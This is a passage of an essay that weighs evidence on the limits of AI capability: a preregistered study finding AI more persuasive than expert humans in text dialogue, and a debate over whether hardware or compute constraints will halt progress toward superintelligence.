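The evidence about persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

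The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours in live sessions and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

These results satisfy two of the prediction's three conditions. The experts were trained, and a threefold advantage is meaningful. The remaining condition is that people act against their own interest. Changing one's opinion on a political issue usually doesn't harm one's interests. A donation does cost money, but someone who gives to a children's charity may be glad to have done so. By contrast, people have a strong reason to resist handing over their savings to a swindler.

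The prediction about persuasion could still be right if taken literally. An experimenter could test it more directly by offering people two bets, one clearly worse than the other, and rewarding a persuader each time someone chose the worse one. The people choosing would have to bet money they could really lose. If AI did much better than trained people at this, the prediction would be hard to defend.

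The results weaken the reason for the prediction more than the prediction itself. If debate champions and professional fundraisers had been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nothing could have beaten the fundraisers by a factor of three. Narayanan and Kapoor could plausibly reply that the limit is lower when people have something to lose, but that would make their claim much narrower. A threefold advantage also doesn't mean that most people gave in, since an increase from one donor in 100 people to three in 100 would be threefold.

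Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. So the AI doesn't seem to have discovered arguments beyond human comprehension. In Bostrom's terms, its advantage looks like one of speed rather than quality. But an AI persuading people outside the experiment would not need to keep to those limits, and an ASI that surpassed people only in speed could still do so by a wide margin.

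All the conversations were in text, which suits a language model. A canvasser on a doorstep can also use tone of voice, facial expression and the awkwardness of refusing someone in person. The experiments don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a human face to face.

### Whether hardware will stop progress first

Another worry is that machines could go further in principle, but nobody will be able to supply enough computing power. In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware, argued that physical limits on hardware will stop progress before machines reach AGI. He thinks that chip designers have already made most of the easy improvements, and that each further step in AI takes exponentially more computation.

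Moving data is an important part of the problem. Suppose a chip can do 100 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, but uses each number in only two operations. It will be idle 98% of the time, and doubling its arithmetic speed won't make the work go any faster. Genewein and colleagues likewise warn that moving data between memory and chips, or from one chip to another, can take up most of the time as models grow.

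Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on making AI software run efficiently, replied that today's systems are far from using all the hardware they have. He added that the models people see were trained on older and smaller groups of chips than those companies have since built. He expected considerable further progress from better software and from hardware already in place.

Fu's reply is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop almost immediately, but it is weaker against the longer-term argument because software can remove only a limited amount of waste. If chips run at 20% of their full speed, perfect software could make them at most five times faster. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation, a fivefold speedup provides about 70% of one step. Further progress would again depend on better chips, more chips or better methods.

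Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing the most. They put yearly growth at about 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware, and 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. If hardware stopped improving, the other two trends would still give a 7.5-fold increase each year. If spending also stopped growing, algorithms alone would give a threefold increase each year, or about 59,000-fold over ten years.

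Those trends could also slow down. Researchers may run out of ways to improve algorithms, as Thorstad would expect, and testing new algorithms often takes large experiments on the same scarce chips. But a halt in hardware progress would not by itself stop AI from improving. Genewein and colleagues list striking mathematical results from 2026, so progress had not stopped within a few months of Dettmers's article.

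Even if Dettmers is right, he has found a limit on how much computation people can afford, not a ceiling on ability. More computation would still help, and cheaper computers or more efficient programs can move the limit. At a ceiling on ability, more computation makes no difference. For example, no number of chips would let anyone improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, or forecast a fair coin better than 50%.

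Genewein and colleagues think the cost of running a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold each year, even if growth in hardware spending slowed. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that more advanced systems might need far more computation than today's, which could cancel out much of the saving. An ASI could therefore remain too expensive for a long time even if physics allowed it.
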